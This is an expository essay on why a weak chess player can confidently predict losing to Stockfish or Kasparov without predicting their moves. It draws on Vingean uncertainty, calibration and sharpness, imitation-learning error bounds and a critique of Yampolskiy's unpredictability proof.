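# Predicting that a stronger chess player will win without predicting the moves

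## The puzzle and the chess needed to follow it

An amateur playing against one of the best chess programs can be almost certain of losing and still have little idea what the program will play next. This raises a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what justifies a belief. The result of a chess game depends on its moves, so a person who cannot predict the moves would seem to have no justification for predicting the result.

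Stockfish is a free chess program that anyone can run at home. Its developers wrote of version 18 that Stockfish is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware, and of version 19 that Stockfish regularly finishes first in championships between programs. These are the developers' own claims, but they are not controversial. A sensible club player would put their chance of losing to Stockfish above 99%. If asked halfway through the game to predict Stockfish's next move, the same player might name two or three candidates but would not bet much on any of them.

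In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, contrasts this with most successful prediction. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and running a model forward step by step, which also predicts where they will be along the way. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, you can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the same shortcut also gives the face after 37 minutes. The club player's knowledge is stranger because it covers the result of the game but not the moves that lead to it.

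Yudkowsky also gives a version with two strong players, in which the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays "Mr. G", a grandmaster who was never in the running for the title. A spectator far weaker than either can only guess their moves by looking for the best one, so the guess in a given position would be the same whoever was to play. The spectator still expects Kasparov to win. Yudkowsky therefore treats the belief that Kasparov is the better player as a belief about where the game will end, and measures its strength by the probability the spectator gives to a Kasparov win. "Kasparov wins" is a vague prediction because a huge number of final positions would fit it, but a huge number of others would refute it.

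### Three questions that come apart

Who will win, what a player will do next, and how the player chooses its moves are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, but answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

Someone who knows nothing about chess can often predict who will win by looking at the two players' records. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, knew how it chose its moves because they had written the procedure. But according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, they had given up the ability to intuit its exact moves in advance.

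*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), one of the founding papers of computer chess, describes an even simpler case, a player that numbers its legal moves and picks one at random. Anyone can fully understand how this player chooses, and any club player can be confident of beating it, but no one, however strong, can do better than chance at guessing its next move.

### Moves, results, engines and ratings

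The only rules that matter here are those that determine which moves are legal and how a game ends. Under the Laws of Chess published by the game's international federation, FIDE (2022), a move is legal if the piece is allowed to move that way and the move does not leave the player's own king under attack. White has 20 legal moves at the start, because each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares, each of the two knights can jump to two squares, and no other piece can move.

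A chess game ends in a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the opposing king so that the opponent has no legal reply. A player also wins if the opponent resigns, and normally if the opponent runs out of time. A game can be drawn by agreement, by stalemate (the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack), or because neither side can still reach checkmate.

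An engine is a program that chooses chess moves. It looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

A rating, usually calculated with the Elo system, is a number fitted to a player's past results and used to compute the score to expect against another rated player. In one list from the engine testers at CCRL (2026), based on 808,907 games between 562 programs, Stockfish 18 ranks first with 4103 points, give or take 12. That list covers a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start on shuffled squares, and its ratings come only from games between programs, so they aren't comparable to a human club player's rating.

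Apart from the choice of who plays White, chess contains no element of chance, and both players see the whole board. Shannon explained that every position is therefore already a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, provided both sides play perfectly from there on. Nobody has a practical method for finding out which of these the starting position is, although Shannon thought the evidence of master games pointed to a draw. The club player is uncertain because the known rules have too many consequences to work through. Since the standard game always begins from the same position, the justification for expecting to lose has to be some fact about the two players.

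### How many games there are

Suppose the engine has 20 legal moves at each turn and the game lasts 40 turns. The engine's moves alone could then form 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵², different sequences. Real positions usually offer more choice. Shannon took 30 legal moves as typical, based on averages the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had compiled from master games. With 30 moves at each turn, there would be about 10⁵⁹ sequences.

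Shannon allowed roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by each player, and arrived at 10¹²⁰ variations for a game of 40 moves a side. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Faster computers hardly help. On the best hardware, Stockfish examines over 500 million positions a second, about 500 times the rate Shannon assumed, but dividing 10¹²⁰ by 500 still leaves more than 10¹¹⁷.

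Once the opponent's replies are filled in and the game is over, each of those sequences has one of three results, a win, a draw or a loss. One way to compare predicting the moves with predicting the result is to count the yes-or-no answers needed to identify the correct possibility if all were equally likely. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities.

| What the forecaster has to name | Possibilities | Yes-or-no answers needed |
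|---|---|---|
| The result | 3 | 1.6 |
| The engine's next move | 20 | 4.3 |
| All 40 of the engine's moves | about 10⁵² | 173 |
| All the moves of both players | about 10¹²⁰ | 399 |

So a forecast of the result is much less detailed than a forecast of the moves and leaves much less to get wrong, which removes some of the mystery. Someone can be ignorant of 173 answers and still know a lot about one or two, just as they can know which country a letter came from without knowing the street.

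But the club player can't tell from coarseness alone which result to expect. Suppose Shannon's random mover replaces the engine. It has the same legal moves to choose from, and its possible sequences are just as numerous and fall under the same three results. The club player is no better at guessing its next move, yet now expects to win. A reader commenting on another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Expected Creative Surprises*, observed that you never know what is coming from an opponent who picks moves at random either, and you can still be fairly confident of victory. The size of the move space and the forecaster's ignorance of the next move are therefore compatible with opposite forecasts of the result, so the forecast must depend on something else.

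### Probability distributions and calibration

We can use probabilities to describe more exactly how "sure" the club player is of the result and how "unsure" of the move. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The club player's distribution over results might be 99.5% for an engine win, 0.4% for a draw and 0.1% for an upset. Their distribution over the engine's next move might be 25% for one capture, 15% for a retreat, and small amounts spread across the other moves.

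In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan discusses his model that assigns a probability to every legal move at every turn of a game. The model starts with the values that strong chess engines give the moves, then accounts for how far each move falls short of the best one and for the player's skill.

A single game can't show whether such probabilities are any good, since a 1% event sometimes happens. One standard test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance occur.

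Calibration is a virtue in a forecaster, but it can take little knowledge to achieve. Suppose someone who has never seen a chess game gives each of the engine's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 moves occurs each turn. Over 40 such turns, the forecaster makes 800 claims at 5%, and 40 of them come true, which is exactly 5%. Arbital gives this example for Deep Blue and notes that the forecaster is guaranteed to be calibrated. The guarantee holds whether the player is a grandmaster or moves at random, so the forecast contains almost no information beyond the number of legal moves.

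One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* called this kind of example "facile" and described a coin that the forecaster knows will land heads 99% of the time. A forecast of 50% heads and 50% tails is perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the claims made at 50% come true. A forecast of 49.9% heads and 50.1% tails is badly calibrated, because the 49.9% claims come true 99% of the time and the 50.1% claims 1% of the time. Yet the two forecasts are practically the same, and both ignore what the forecaster knows about the coin. The reader seems right, at least, that calibration alone doesn't make a forecast good.

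Statisticians call the missing ingredient sharpness, meaning how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability on a few outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. It illustrates the need for both with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round the computer draws a number that stands for the current state of the weather, and then an outcome scattered around that number. An ideal forecaster sees the current state and centres the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the current state and issues the same broad forecast every time, based on the long-run average. A common graphical check of calibration produces essentially the same flat plot for both, although the ideal forecaster's predictions are plainly more useful. The paper deals with continuous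 quantities such as wind speed, whereas chess moves are separate options, but the distinction still applies. The person who says 5% for everything is calibrated, but their forecast has the least possible sharpness.

Sharp predictions also need to be well calibrated. When Regan expanded his model, its fits became 5 to 50 times sharper, but it gave near-zero probability to some moves that the players had made.

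Someone who gave one third each to a win, a draw and a loss would be calibrated about results, by the same arithmetic as before, while knowing nothing about the players. The club player's forecast of an engine win is very sharp, and over many such games it would also prove calibrated. For the next move, however, the club player has to choose between a calibrated but nearly flat forecast and a sharper one that will often be wrong. The puzzle is where the extra information about the result comes from, if not from predicting the moves.

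There are four main accounts of what the forecast is based on. The first is that the club player knows the engine's goal, which is to win, and its competence, meaning how reliably it finds moves that serve the goal. The second, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that the club player adopts the intentional stance, predicting the engine by crediting it with beliefs, goals and rational choice. The third is that the forecast is a statistical prediction. Stronger players have usually beaten weaker ones, and the club player expects the pattern to continue without needing to know why. The fourth is that the forecast is based on a mechanistic model, a description of the engine's parts and steps from which a person could work out how it will behave.

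## The argument that predicting every move requires equal skill

All four accounts have to be consistent with the club player's inability to predict the engine's moves. A five-step argument, usually made about Deep Blue, concludes that no one can predict the moves of a clearly stronger player.

1. Suppose a club player knows which move Stockfish would choose in every position.
2. In a game against someone else, the club player can make Stockfish's move each time their turn comes.
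3. The game then goes exactly as it would have gone with Stockfish in the club player's seat, and it ends in the same result.
4. Over many games, the club player scores as well as Stockfish.
5. No club player scores anywhere near as well as Stockfish, so no club player knows Stockfish's move in every position.

The argument also applies if Stockfish doesn't always play the same move in a given position. If it chose one move 70% of the time and another 30%, a club player who knew the probabilities for every position could pick moves at random in the same proportions and would score as well as Stockfish on average.

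### From a rejected story to Vinge's Principle

The argument began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a prize-winning science fiction novelist, spent part of his last year of high school working on "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. According to Author Wars, the story was first published in the March 1966 issue of the magazine *Analog*. In it, a general warns that nobody can outthink something that is by definition smarter than they are.

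Vinge meant to write next what he considered the important story, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never did. In his notes, in Barnes & Noble's excerpt from *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that he once tried a similar story and that *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise.

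Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls the reasoning behind Campbell's verdict silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. That is a fair reply to the claim that we can't describe what we haven't experienced, but it doesn't address the narrower problem of showing in detail a skill the author lacks. An author who is poor at chess can write that the heroine beat the world champion in a brilliant game, but if the novel has to print the moves, the author must either compose a brilliant game or copy one from someone who could.

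In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky applied the idea to chess while describing a position he attributed to Vinge. On that view, knowing where Deep Blue would move requires playing at Deep Blue's level, so the future after the creation of smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky said he advocated a rival view. The premise about chess is much easier to accept than the conclusion about the future, because someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move may still know that it will win.

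Arbital's *Vinge's Law* gives the rule for fiction in Yudkowsky's wording: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to say that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. But Arbital adds that we can become surer of the result even as we become less sure of the next move, a combination it calls Vingean uncertainty.

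### What the argument takes for granted

The first step assumes knowledge of the player's move in every position, and the argument fails with much less. If an engine always plays the same move in the same position, a patient amateur could search for a sequence of moves that beats it, perhaps by borrowing a stronger program's moves, and memorize the sequence. The amateur would then know every move the engine would make in that game, and would win without having become better at chess. But this knowledge covers only one game. To match the engine's results against other people, who can play whatever they like, the amateur would need to know the engine's move in any position those people could reach.

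The predictions also have to arrive in time. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle* asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its computations by hand on paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Even at the generous rate of one position a second, a person would need almost 16 years to get through the 500 million positions that Stockfish can examine in one second. The reader is right that a person could in principle work out the moves this way. The copying argument only rules out a weaker player doing so within the time limits of a game.

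The last condition is that the predictor has no outside help. Arbital's wording is "without machine aid", which excludes running a copy of the engine. A puzzle from Stanford's *CS64* (2022), a course on computation in puzzles and games, illustrates that help from people matters too. A scammer who is bad at chess plays a group of grandmasters, with White in half the games and Black in the rest, and promises to win or draw at least half.

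The trick works on pairs of boards. The scammer waits for the grandmaster who has White on one board to move, then makes the same move as White on the other board. When the grandmaster there replies, the scammer copies the reply onto the first board. The two grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the scammer either wins one game and loses one or draws both. The scammer gets an even score against grandmasters and always has a grandmaster's move available when one is needed. Steps 2 to 4 of the argument therefore hold for the scammer, but it doesn't follow that the scammer has any skill.

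Novelists use the same gaps when they write characters cleverer than themselves. According to *Vinge's Law*, which draws on a writing guide by Yudkowsky, an author is free to choose only puzzles the character can solve, and so doesn't have to deal with every position. The author can also plant useful resources in earlier chapters. Authors also have more time, and the novelist Larry Niven has observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Yudkowsky warns in the guide that these devices have limits.

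### Moves that a weaker player can predict

A weaker player can predict some of a stronger player's moves. If Stockfish's king is under attack and it has only one legal reply, anyone who knows the rules can name its next move. Other moves are optional but obvious, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a queen. In the opening, strong players often follow memorised sequences, and professionals prepare for particular opponents by studying the openings those opponents like. An amateur who has read the same books can sometimes predict a grandmaster's first ten moves. The copying argument still holds, because a person who can copy only these moves will have to choose their own once the game becomes difficult.

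The argument does not hold when the weaker player can play perfectly. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* restricts the principle to "rich" domains, which are too complicated for a reasoner of the given level to make perfect decisions, and gives noughts and crosses as a contrasting example. Most adults who have played a few games can learn never to lose, and a superintelligent opponent would have no better strategy.

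In some chess positions, a weaker player can get the same result as a much stronger one. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. Most of those solutions are far too large to memorise, but a club player can learn to win with a king and rook against a lone king, and Stockfish can't improve on that result.

Perfect play by both sides doesn't make every move predictable. Arbital treats superhuman play and unpredictable play as the same thing when it says that neither is possible once an optimal strategy is known. In noughts and crosses, all nine opening squares lead to a draw with best play, so an expert facing a perfect opponent knows the result in advance but can't predict which square the opponent will take first.

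### Why equal skill does not bring equal moves

The copying argument is that anyone who can predict a player's every move can play at least as well as that player. It doesn't follow that a player as strong as Stockfish would know what Stockfish was going to do. Two copies of Shannon's random mover are equally strong, but in a position with 20 legal moves they choose the same one only one time in 20. Some grandmasters prefer to start by advancing the king's pawn and others the queen's pawn, and you can't tell which of two grandmasters prefers which from the fact that they have the same rating.

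The club player may be uncertain about the engine's next move for two reasons. The engine may find a move the club player would never have considered, or there may be several good moves and no way to tell which it will pick. Only the first reason depends on the gap in skill, because an opponent as strong as the engine would still face the second.

Failing to guess a player's moves is poor evidence that the player is stronger, because two equal players can surprise each other throughout a game.

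### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the argument as a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so he concludes that no person can accurately predict its decisions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Event Horizon Thesis*, last edited in 2012, contains essentially the same argument, along with the reply that the argument doesn't rule out all predictions.

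The first inference, that someone who can predict decisions can also make them, works well for chess because anyone can move a piece. It is weaker where carrying out a decision takes skill. Knowing where a tennis champion will aim the next shot doesn't enable someone else to hit it, and a weaker player might be foolish to try. Yampolskiy could answer that the person only needs to know what to decide in the superintelligence's place, which seems a reasonable fix.

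The second inference, that someone who makes the same decisions is equally smart, depends on what "smart" means. AISafety.info defines intelligence as the capacity to choose actions that achieve one's goals. A person who could make all of a superintelligence's decisions, unaided and in time, would then be equally intelligent almost by definition. The Stanford scammer doesn't meet this condition because the grandmasters supply the moves. Someone who thinks intelligence also includes how efficiently a mind learns would require more than matching decisions. The reader who proposed calculating Deep Blue's moves by hand raises this concern, pointing out that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, trained on far more games than a human could play in a lifetime.

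The proof seems sound if the missing conditions are added and intelligence is defined as success at choosing actions, but it shows only that a person could not predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions. It doesn't rule out a person predicting 999 out of every 1,000. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability is suitably narrow, since it rules out only predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently". He also allows that better-than-random statistical prediction is possible. He thinks there is a general limit on how well it can do, but the proof doesn't give a figure for that limit, and measurements of how often people guess stronger players' moves are a better guide to it.

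He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This can't hold for all agents, since the random mover is weak but still unpredictable. It might hold for agents that choose their moves for a purpose, though even then it would need an exception for forced replies.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. An inability to predict moves isn't enough to establish this, because some guarantees about a result don't depend on predicting anything. A competent player with a king and rook against a lone king can force checkmate whatever the opponent plays. Some predictions about behavior also remain possible. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows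 that it won't reach out and upset the board.

### How misses build up over a game

The copying argument assumes perfect prediction, but small error rates compound over a game. A predictor with a 99% chance of naming each move correctly has about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of naming every move in a 40-move game. At 95% per move, the chance is about 13%.

| Chance of naming each move | Average misses in 40 moves | Chance of no miss |
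|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 20 | about 1 in a trillion |

To have an even chance of predicting every move in a game, a predictor must get about 98.3% of moves right. This figure assumes that all moves are equally hard to predict and that misses are independent. Misses probably cluster in complicated games, which would leave more games without any. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a game without a miss could be anywhere from 60% to 99%, depending on how the misses are distributed.

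If someone is copying the moves as well as predicting them, a miss also leads to a position that the stronger player might never have reached, where the copier's accuracy may be much worse. Researchers who train programs to imitate experts have the same problem. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the imitator departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The imitator's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by at most *T*²ε, because the first departure could occur at any of *T* steps, with a probability of at most ε at each, and can affect at most *T* steps. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound.

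With *T* at 40 and ε at 1%, the bound is 16 out of a possible 40. At 5% it is 80, which exceeds the possible 40 and so sets no limit. In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, showed that the loss can grow only in proportion to the length if the imitator also trains on the situations its own choices lead to and its mistakes are recoverable.

Copying errors do less harm in chess than the squared bound suggests, because a game is scored only once, at the end. A copier's result can differ from the stronger player's only if the copier gets at least one move wrong. With 99% accuracy and the table's assumptions, that happens in at most a third of games.

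Many of those misses will also be harmless. If two moves have the same engine value in the model that Regan (2024) uses, a copier who plays one when the stronger player would have played the other loses nothing by that measure. A predictor who was right only half the time, but whose wrong guesses were always equally good moves, would play as well as the stronger player and much better than a predictor who was right 99% of the time but lost a queen on the remaining moves. The copying argument therefore shows that a weaker player's predictions must include enough harmful misses to account for the difference in results.

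We can use the club player's forecast to estimate a rough upper limit on how accurately they predict Stockfish's moves. They forecast a 0.4% chance of a draw and a 0.1% chance of a win, which gives an expected score of 0.3% if a draw counts as half a point. Suppose the club player tried to beat Stockfish by playing whatever they predicted Stockfish would play. In games where every prediction was correct, Stockfish would in effect be playing itself, and the club player would score about 50%. For the expected score to be only 0.3%, at most about 0.6% of games can be like this. Over 40 moves, on the same assumptions as the table, the club player's accuracy can then be at most about 88% per move. The copying argument therefore allows for a club player who predicts most of Stockfish's moves correctly and still loses almost every game.

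## Predicting the result from a player's goal and competence

Yudkowsky explains the club player's forecast by comparing it to a car journey. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He doesn't know the neighbourhood, so he can't tell which way the friend will go at each junction. Even with his flight leaving soon, he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. If the friend lived in another part of the city, every turn might be different, but Yudkowsky would be just as confident.

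The passenger believes that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He can believe all this without knowing anything about the city himself, not even a street name.

On this account, a chess spectator is in the same situation as the passenger. Kasparov's goal is to reach any position that counts as a win for him. In a discussion of *Aiming at the Target*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, a contributor similarly describes someone driving to the supermarket as aiming for a whole region of possible outcomes. The spectator knows which region Kasparov is aiming for and trusts him to reach it, so the spectator can predict a win without predicting the moves.

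Knowing a player's goal is separate from knowing how competent it is. Arbital gives the example of a well-designed alien machine. We might infer from the machine that its makers were extremely intelligent without knowing what they ultimately wanted. We can also infer a goal from results. Someone who had never learned the rules of chess could notice that Kasparov's games keep ending with his opponent's king trapped, guess that this was his goal, and expect it to happen again.

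Unlike a chess player, the driver in the airport example has no opponent. Kasparov's opponent, Mr. G, also wants to win, and he is good enough to beat almost anyone alive. If a goal and a high level of competence were sufficient, the spectator could predict a win for either player with equal confidence. To predict that Kasparov will win, the spectator has to believe that he is *more* competent than Mr. G, and most spectators believe this because of the two players' past results.

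Yudkowsky says the passenger doesn't even need to know where in the city the journey starts. But the passenger does need to know that the car can reach the airport in time. Similarly, a forecast that Kasparov will win assumes that he starts with all his pieces.

### An imitator with the same move probabilities

Yudkowsky argues against the idea that the spectator reaches a confident forecast of the result by combining vague predictions of what Kasparov will play at each turn.

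Yudkowsky imagines sitting in a box while someone feeds him chess positions. For each position, he gives the probability that Kasparov would make each legal move, and a computer picks a move at random according to those probabilities. He calls the resulting player Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov. Arbital describes a similar player, RandomBlue, which draws its moves from a person's probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. Both imitate an expert using a weaker player's predictions.

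In every position, Yudkowsky makes the same prediction about the imitator's next move as about Kasparov's. But he expects to lose badly to Kasparov and to beat the imitator easily. The imitator has only Yudkowsky's knowledge of chess, and it uses that knowledge badly. Yudkowsky would always play the move that looked best to him, whereas the imitator plays that move only some of the time.

Yudkowsky says the imitator will sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make, such as opening by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. One reader objected that if Yudkowsky were sure Kasparov would never do this, he should give the move a probability of almost zero, and then the imitator would almost never play it. The reader is right about moves that the forecaster knows to be terrible, but the imitator can also lose by playing moves that look reasonable to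 the forecaster.

### One winning move in three

Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C. One wins and the other two lose. The forecaster can't work out which one wins, but gives A a 60% chance of being the winning move, B 30% and C 10%.

A forecaster may be sure that exactly one of the moves A, B and C wins, and give them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% of being that move. If an expert always finds the winning move, the forecaster should give the same probabilities to the expert playing each one. The forecaster is then certain that the expert will win, but quite unsure which move the expert will play.

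The imitator plays A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 10% of the time, whichever move wins. The chance that A is the winning move and the imitator plays it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance is 9% for B and 1% for C, so the imitator wins 46% of the time. It would pass five independent tests only about 2% of the time, while the expert would pass all five every time.

The expert and the imitator have the same probability of making each move, but only the expert's move depends on which move wins. A list of move probabilities leaves out this dependence, so it isn't enough to predict the result.

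The example also shows how Vingean uncertainty can arise. Suppose the player is only as strong as the forecaster, sees the position the same way and picks the move that looks best. The forecaster can be sure that this player will choose A, but gives them only a 60% chance of winning. When the expert takes over, the forecaster's confidence in A drops from 100% to 60%, while confidence in a win rises from 60% to 100%.

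The imitator's chances depend on how much the forecaster knows. The table gives those chances for forecasters with different levels of knowledge, assuming their probabilities are calibrated. The expert wins every time in all four cases.

| Forecaster's chances for A, B and C | Forecaster wins by playing A | Imitator wins | Imitator wins five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
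| 90%, 5%, 5% | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 60% | 46% | 2% |
| A third each | 33% | 33% | 0.4% |

The less the forecaster knows about the position, the worse the imitator plays. A forecaster who knows the answer produces an imitator as good as the expert, which is consistent with the copying argument. Another of Yudkowsky's readers proposed an imitator built from Kasparov's predictions of his own moves and expected it to be extremely strong. The reader added that if Kasparov could solve chess completely, he and his imitator would be equally strong.

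Real experts do miss winning moves. An expert who found the right move 95% of the time would pass five tests in a row about 77% of the time, still far more often than the imitator. Most chess positions also leave more room for error than these tests, because a strong player can often recover from a small mistake.

### What a forecaster with unlimited reasoning would know

Identical predictions of every move can go with opposite predictions of the result. According to Arbital, this is possible only because the forecaster lacks logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows.

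As in any chess position, the board and the rules already determine whether A wins, so the forecaster says 60% only because it hasn't worked out the answer. A logically omniscient forecaster would know which move wins, be certain that the expert would play it, and produce an imitator that played it too.

A logically omniscient forecaster could use the move probabilities for every position to calculate the probability of every possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games each side wins. Two players with the same move probabilities in every position would therefore have the same chance of beating a given opponent. No human forecaster can do this calculation, so knowing that an expert chooses moves because they lead to a win gives the forecaster information they couldn't work out from the move probabilities.

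Hidden information can have the same effect. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, and one contestant has peeked while another guesses. An onlooker who hasn't peeked might give both contestants the same probability of choosing each box, but would expect the one who peeked to win. Chess is unusual because the expert can have this kind of advantage while looking at the same board as everyone else.

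How much a player's goal helps in predicting the result therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the player. Abram Demski illustrates this in *Vingean Agency* with Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob can't predict what Alice will do, but he expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. For example, a club player who sees a way for Stockfish to force checkmate can be confident that Stockfish will win, even if it chooses another way.

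Bob also has little reason to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. But if Bob comes to understand the situation better than Alice, he can predict her behaviour in other ways, and this kind of agency disappears. Demski says he understands how the ants in his house find food, but it is usually easier for him to think of them as simply finding it.

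*Relative Abstracted Agency*, by a writer using the name Audere, makes a similar distinction between ways of predicting. "Terminalizing" means predicting mainly from a target's goals, as a savvy amateur does when forecasting the result of a game against Stockfish or the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. "Projecting" means asking which action would be best for someone with the target's goals and resources. Audere's example is a competent player with a small but real chance of beating the version of Stockfish they face. That player can guess Stockfish's next move accurately enough for the guesses to be worth making.

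Audere proposes measuring how much something counts as an agent to a given forecaster by comparing the value of two yes-or-no answers, one about the thing's goals and one about its physical state. For a rock, the answer about its physical state is worth more. But the measure seems to give the wrong result for chess. The club player already knows that Stockfish is trying to win, so another answer about its goals would be worth almost nothing. To get a sensible result, we would have to measure the value of the information to someone who didn't yet know the goal.

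### Whether a surprising move is a good sign

Yudkowsky also claims that the more a stronger opponent's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. If Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, Yudkowsky groans, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed. He would be delighted if the imitator made the same move in the same position, because it would probably be a blunder.

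Arbital argues that if Deep Blue plays a move the forecaster didn't expect, it must have scored that move higher than the expected one. The expected move might be worse than the forecaster thought. But the unexpected move also had to beat all the other moves, which the forecaster considered unlikely, so it is probably much better than the forecaster thought.

This assumes that the player is an expert. Suppose that in the three-move example there is a 10% chance the player is choosing at random, with each move equally likely. Out of 3,000 such players, 2,700 would be experts and 300 random movers. All the experts would win, as would 100 of the random movers, so the initial forecast of a win is about 93%.

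Now suppose the player chooses C. Of the 2,700 experts, 270 would play C, and so would 100 of the random movers. All 270 experts win, but only 10 of the random movers do, because C is the winning move 10% of the time. That makes 280 winners out of 370, or 76%.

| Move played | Chance that the player is an expert | Forecast of a win |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 93% |
| A | 94% | 98% |
| B | 89% | 92% |
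| C | 73% | 76% |

The most surprising move reduces confidence the most, because experts rarely play it and random movers play it as often as any other. When the imitator replaces the random mover, the forecast falls less, from 95% to 91%. The imitator plays C exactly as often as the expert, so seeing C doesn't help identify which one is playing. The forecast still falls because the imitator seldom wins when it plays C.

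Even if the forecaster were certain that the player was an expert, a surprising move could not raise the forecast in this example, because the forecast would already be 100% and would stay there whatever the expert played.

A surprising move can raise a forecaster's confidence that a player will win only if the forecaster is unsure how good the player's position is. Suppose an expert can choose between a quiet move that wins half the time and a queen sacrifice. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice wins by force and a 90% chance that it loses. The expert will make the sacrifice only if it works. The forecast of a win starts at 55%, rises to 100% if the expert makes the sacrifice and falls to 50% after the quiet move. If a surprising move raises the forecast, some less surprising move has to lower it, since the forecasts after each possible move must average out to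 the original one.

In this position, Yudkowsky's claim can hold even if there is some doubt about the player. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the player moves at random, makes the sacrifice half the time, and never wins. The forecast chance of a win starts just under 50% and rises to 64% after the sacrifice. If the chance that the player moves at random is more than about 20%, the sacrifice lowers the forecast instead.

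Even when a player is definitely an expert, a surprising move can lower the forecast that they will win. Suppose an engine appears able to capture a queen for free, and the forecaster gives a 90% chance that the capture wins and a 10% chance that it loses to a hidden trap. The engine could instead retreat, which wins half the time. The forecast starts at 95%. If the engine retreats, the forecaster learns that there was a trap, and the forecast drops to 50%. The retreat was surprising because the expected move was worse than it looked, a possibility that Arbital considers less likely.

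Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds when the forecaster is confident that the player is competent, is unsure about the position, and has reason to think that the surprising move has hidden strengths. These conditions are often met when a club player believes they are ahead and Stockfish gives up a piece. They are less likely to be met when the player giving up the piece is already losing and may be trying something desperate. If the club player is already 99.5% sure of losing, a surprising move can raise their forecast of a Stockfish win by at most half a percentage point.

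Kasparov may have made this kind of inference wrongly in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of Deep Blue's designers said that a glitch in the first game made the program play a random move instead of one it had analysed. Kasparov mistook the move for deeper strategy. He won the game, but was supposedly so shaken that he played too cautiously in the rest of the match. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston reports that the author Nate Silver has also argued that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, but Boyd adds that its exact effect on his play will never be fully understood.

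If the designer's account is correct, Kasparov correctly judged Deep Blue to be a strong player but mistakenly attributed this particular move to its strength. In the three-move example, the player is either an expert or a random mover, but a real player can be an expert on nearly every move and still malfunction on one. A forecaster who sees a bizarre move should also consider that it may be a malfunction.

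### Pinball machines and balls in valleys

One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that unpredictable steps with a predictable ending are a sign of intelligence. The reader pointed out that we can't calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but we know gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

The objection shows that we can't infer a mind, or even a goal, from a predictable ending and an unpredictable path, because Kasparov's games and a pinball's motion both have these features.

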